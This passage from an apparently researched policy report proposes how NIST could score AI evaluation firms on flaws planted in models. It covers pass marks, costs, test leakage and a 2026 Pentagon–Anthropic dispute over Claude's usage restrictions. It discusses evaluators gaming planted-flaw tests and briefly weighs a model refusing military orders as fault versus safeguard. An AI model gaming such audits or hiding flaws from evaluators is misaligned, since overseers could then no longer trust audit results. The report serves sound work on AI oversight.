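With five flaws per model and a correlation of 0.2, the 40 flaws provide only about as much information as 22 independent ones. The relevant correlation is between A's advantage over B on different flaws in the same model, since a model that is equally hard for both firms favours neither. The 0.2 is a guess, but NIST could estimate the real value after a round or two.

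NIST could use more models or put more flaws in each. With the same correlation, it would need the following to match 120 unrelated flaws:

| Flaws per model | Flaws needed | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 72 |
| 5 | 216 | 44 |
| 10 | 336 | 34 |

Putting five flaws in each model instead of one greatly reduces the number of models needed. Using ten flaws would save only ten more models, and the extra flaws might interfere with each other.

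Even 44 models would be expensive. Suppose each model costs $50,000 to prepare and each firm spends $10,000 of staff time on it. With six firms, the eight-model round would cost about $880,000 and a 44-model round about $4.8 million, before grading. These prices are invented, but at any realistic prices, establishing which of two fairly good firms is better would cost several times as much as the eight-model round.

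### Pass marks and bands

NIST could save that money by not ranking the firms. Suppose all six were equally skilled and any two of them differed on 35% of the flaws. In a 40-flaw round, the best and worst scores would typically be about seven flaws apart, which is wider than the gap between A and B. A ranking would therefore show a winner and a loser even though the firms were equally skilled. NIST could test each gap for significance, but six firms make 15 pairs, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one pair would wrongly appear different.

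A pass mark answers an easier question, whether a firm is good enough to hire. Suppose the mark is 20 of the 40 flaws. Allowing for the same correlation of 0.2, the approximate chances are:

| Firm's long-run hit rate | Passes a given round | Fails twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | Less than 0.1% |
| 55% | 72% | 8% |
| 30% | 3% | 95% |

The test reliably separates a 70% firm from a 30% one. It is less fair to the 55% firm, which is above the mark in the long run but fails the test more than a quarter of the time. The contract should therefore allow a retest before GSA drops a firm.

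Agencies might also want to know which firms are well above the mark, and NIST could put those in a higher band. Because the 40 flaws count as 22, the margin of error on A's 70% is about 19 percentage points either way, so the data can support only two or three wide bands. Even then, a firm near a boundary could land in either band by luck. A and B would probably share a band, and an agency could reasonably choose between them on price or on their results for the kind of flaw it worries about most.

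The hit rates should be public too. If half of all systems have a serious flaw, as before, the chance that a system has one is still 23% when A reports it clean, but is now 31% when B does. Together the two firms found 32 of the 40 flaws, so the chance falls to 17% if both report a system clean. An agency that can afford two evaluations may therefore gain more from hiring both firms than from knowing which is better.

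Pass marks also weaken the motive for gaming. In a ranking, finding one more flaw can move a firm from third place to first, so every firm has a reason to practise for the test. A firm comfortably above a pass mark gains little from practising. It also has less reason to improve, which is the best argument for a higher band.

### Few vendors and small firms

The field of AI evaluators is small, and a hard test could make it smaller. If only two of the six firms passed, agencies would face long waits and high prices, and would be reluctant to drop either firm later. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners. GSA should therefore set the first pass mark low, announce any increase a year ahead, and treat the first round as practice, with no effect on orders. NIST should still publish the scores, so that weak firms cannot do badly in the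 practice round and then withdraw unnoticed.

A comparison could also bring in new firms. Written proposals favour companies with a long record of government work, which a new evaluator cannot have, but a good score would give it other evidence of its ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting graduate students and professors as auditors after some extra training. A university team could enter the midyear sitting to find out how it compares with established firms.

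The burden would fall hardest on small entrants. NIST set the limit for a small business at $19 million in its 2025 notice, and many specialised evaluators are probably below it. If each model took one person a week, the eight-model round would take eight weeks of work. That is only about 1.5% of a year's work for a firm of twelve, but it would occupy the people clients most want. The government can reduce the burden by paying a realistic fee and having every agency accept the same result. By Schoemaker's figures, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification costs a company about $37,000 a year. If four agencies each demanded a separate test at that price, even a fairly successful small firm might give up on federal work.

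### Leaked targets and narrowed methods

Six firms would handle each target, and at least some would use commercial AI tools to examine it. A description of a planted flaw could end up in an AI company's records, or an employee could remember it and later join a competitor. Retiring the targets every year would limit the damage. NIST could also make each firm's copy slightly different, for example by changing the name of an invented benefits applicant, so that it could trace leaked material to its source. To detect leaks to AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether someone trained a model on the test.

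Even if NIST retires targets, firms can still learn to spot traces of how it builds them, much as an invented name helped one team in Anthropic's auditing game. NIST should switch target-building contractors every few years and look closely at any firm whose scores improve each year while its results on faults hidden in real jobs stay the same.

A more serious worry is that evaluators will stop looking for anything NIST does not plant. If NIST plants privacy leaks and outdated rules because they are easy to grade, firms will hire people who are good at finding those. They may then miss new kinds of failure, and finding these is one of the main reasons to hire a red team. The separate credit for unplanted flaws would help, and the contract should let firms choose their own methods. GSA should also let agencies hire a specialist that has no score when no suitable comparison exists, for instance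 to audit a training run. It would need to limit that exception, or firms that expect to fail will describe all their work as specialised.

### A buyer with political aims

A government can also use its purchasing power against a company for political reasons. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic said this had lost it billions of dollars in business.

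The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked a government-wide ban on the company. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes both rulings.

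A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could stop it from working when the military needed it. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

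Anthropic sells AI, but a department could put similar pressure on an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator reports that a targeting system sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks, and the programme's supporters call the firm ideological. If the department also ran the comparison, it could choose test targets the firm was bad at evaluating, or change what counts as a flaw. Officials may disagree about flaws. One may see a model's refusal to carry out a military order as a dangerous fault, while another sees it as a necessary safeguard. The comparison should score only whether the evaluator noticed that the model refuses, and under what conditions. The agency can then decide whether it wants a model that refuses in those conditions.

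The dispute could also distort the scores. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied lets an agency bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for the agency's work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. An evaluator whose auditing software runs on Claude, as AuditBench's did, might have to rebuild it on another model before taking Pentagon orders. Its published hit rate would then apply to software that the Pentagon cannot use. NIST should record which AI models each firm used and offer a retest after a major change.

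Having NIST run the test offers only partial protection, because NIST answers to the same president as the Pentagon. The multinational board that Brundage and colleagues propose would be harder for one government to control, but it would take years to set up, and defence agencies might refuse to rely on it. Until then, the most practical safeguards are to fix the rules before each round and to publish every score. A government could still refuse to hire the firm with the best results, but it would have to do so in public, and the firm could use its score as evidence in court.
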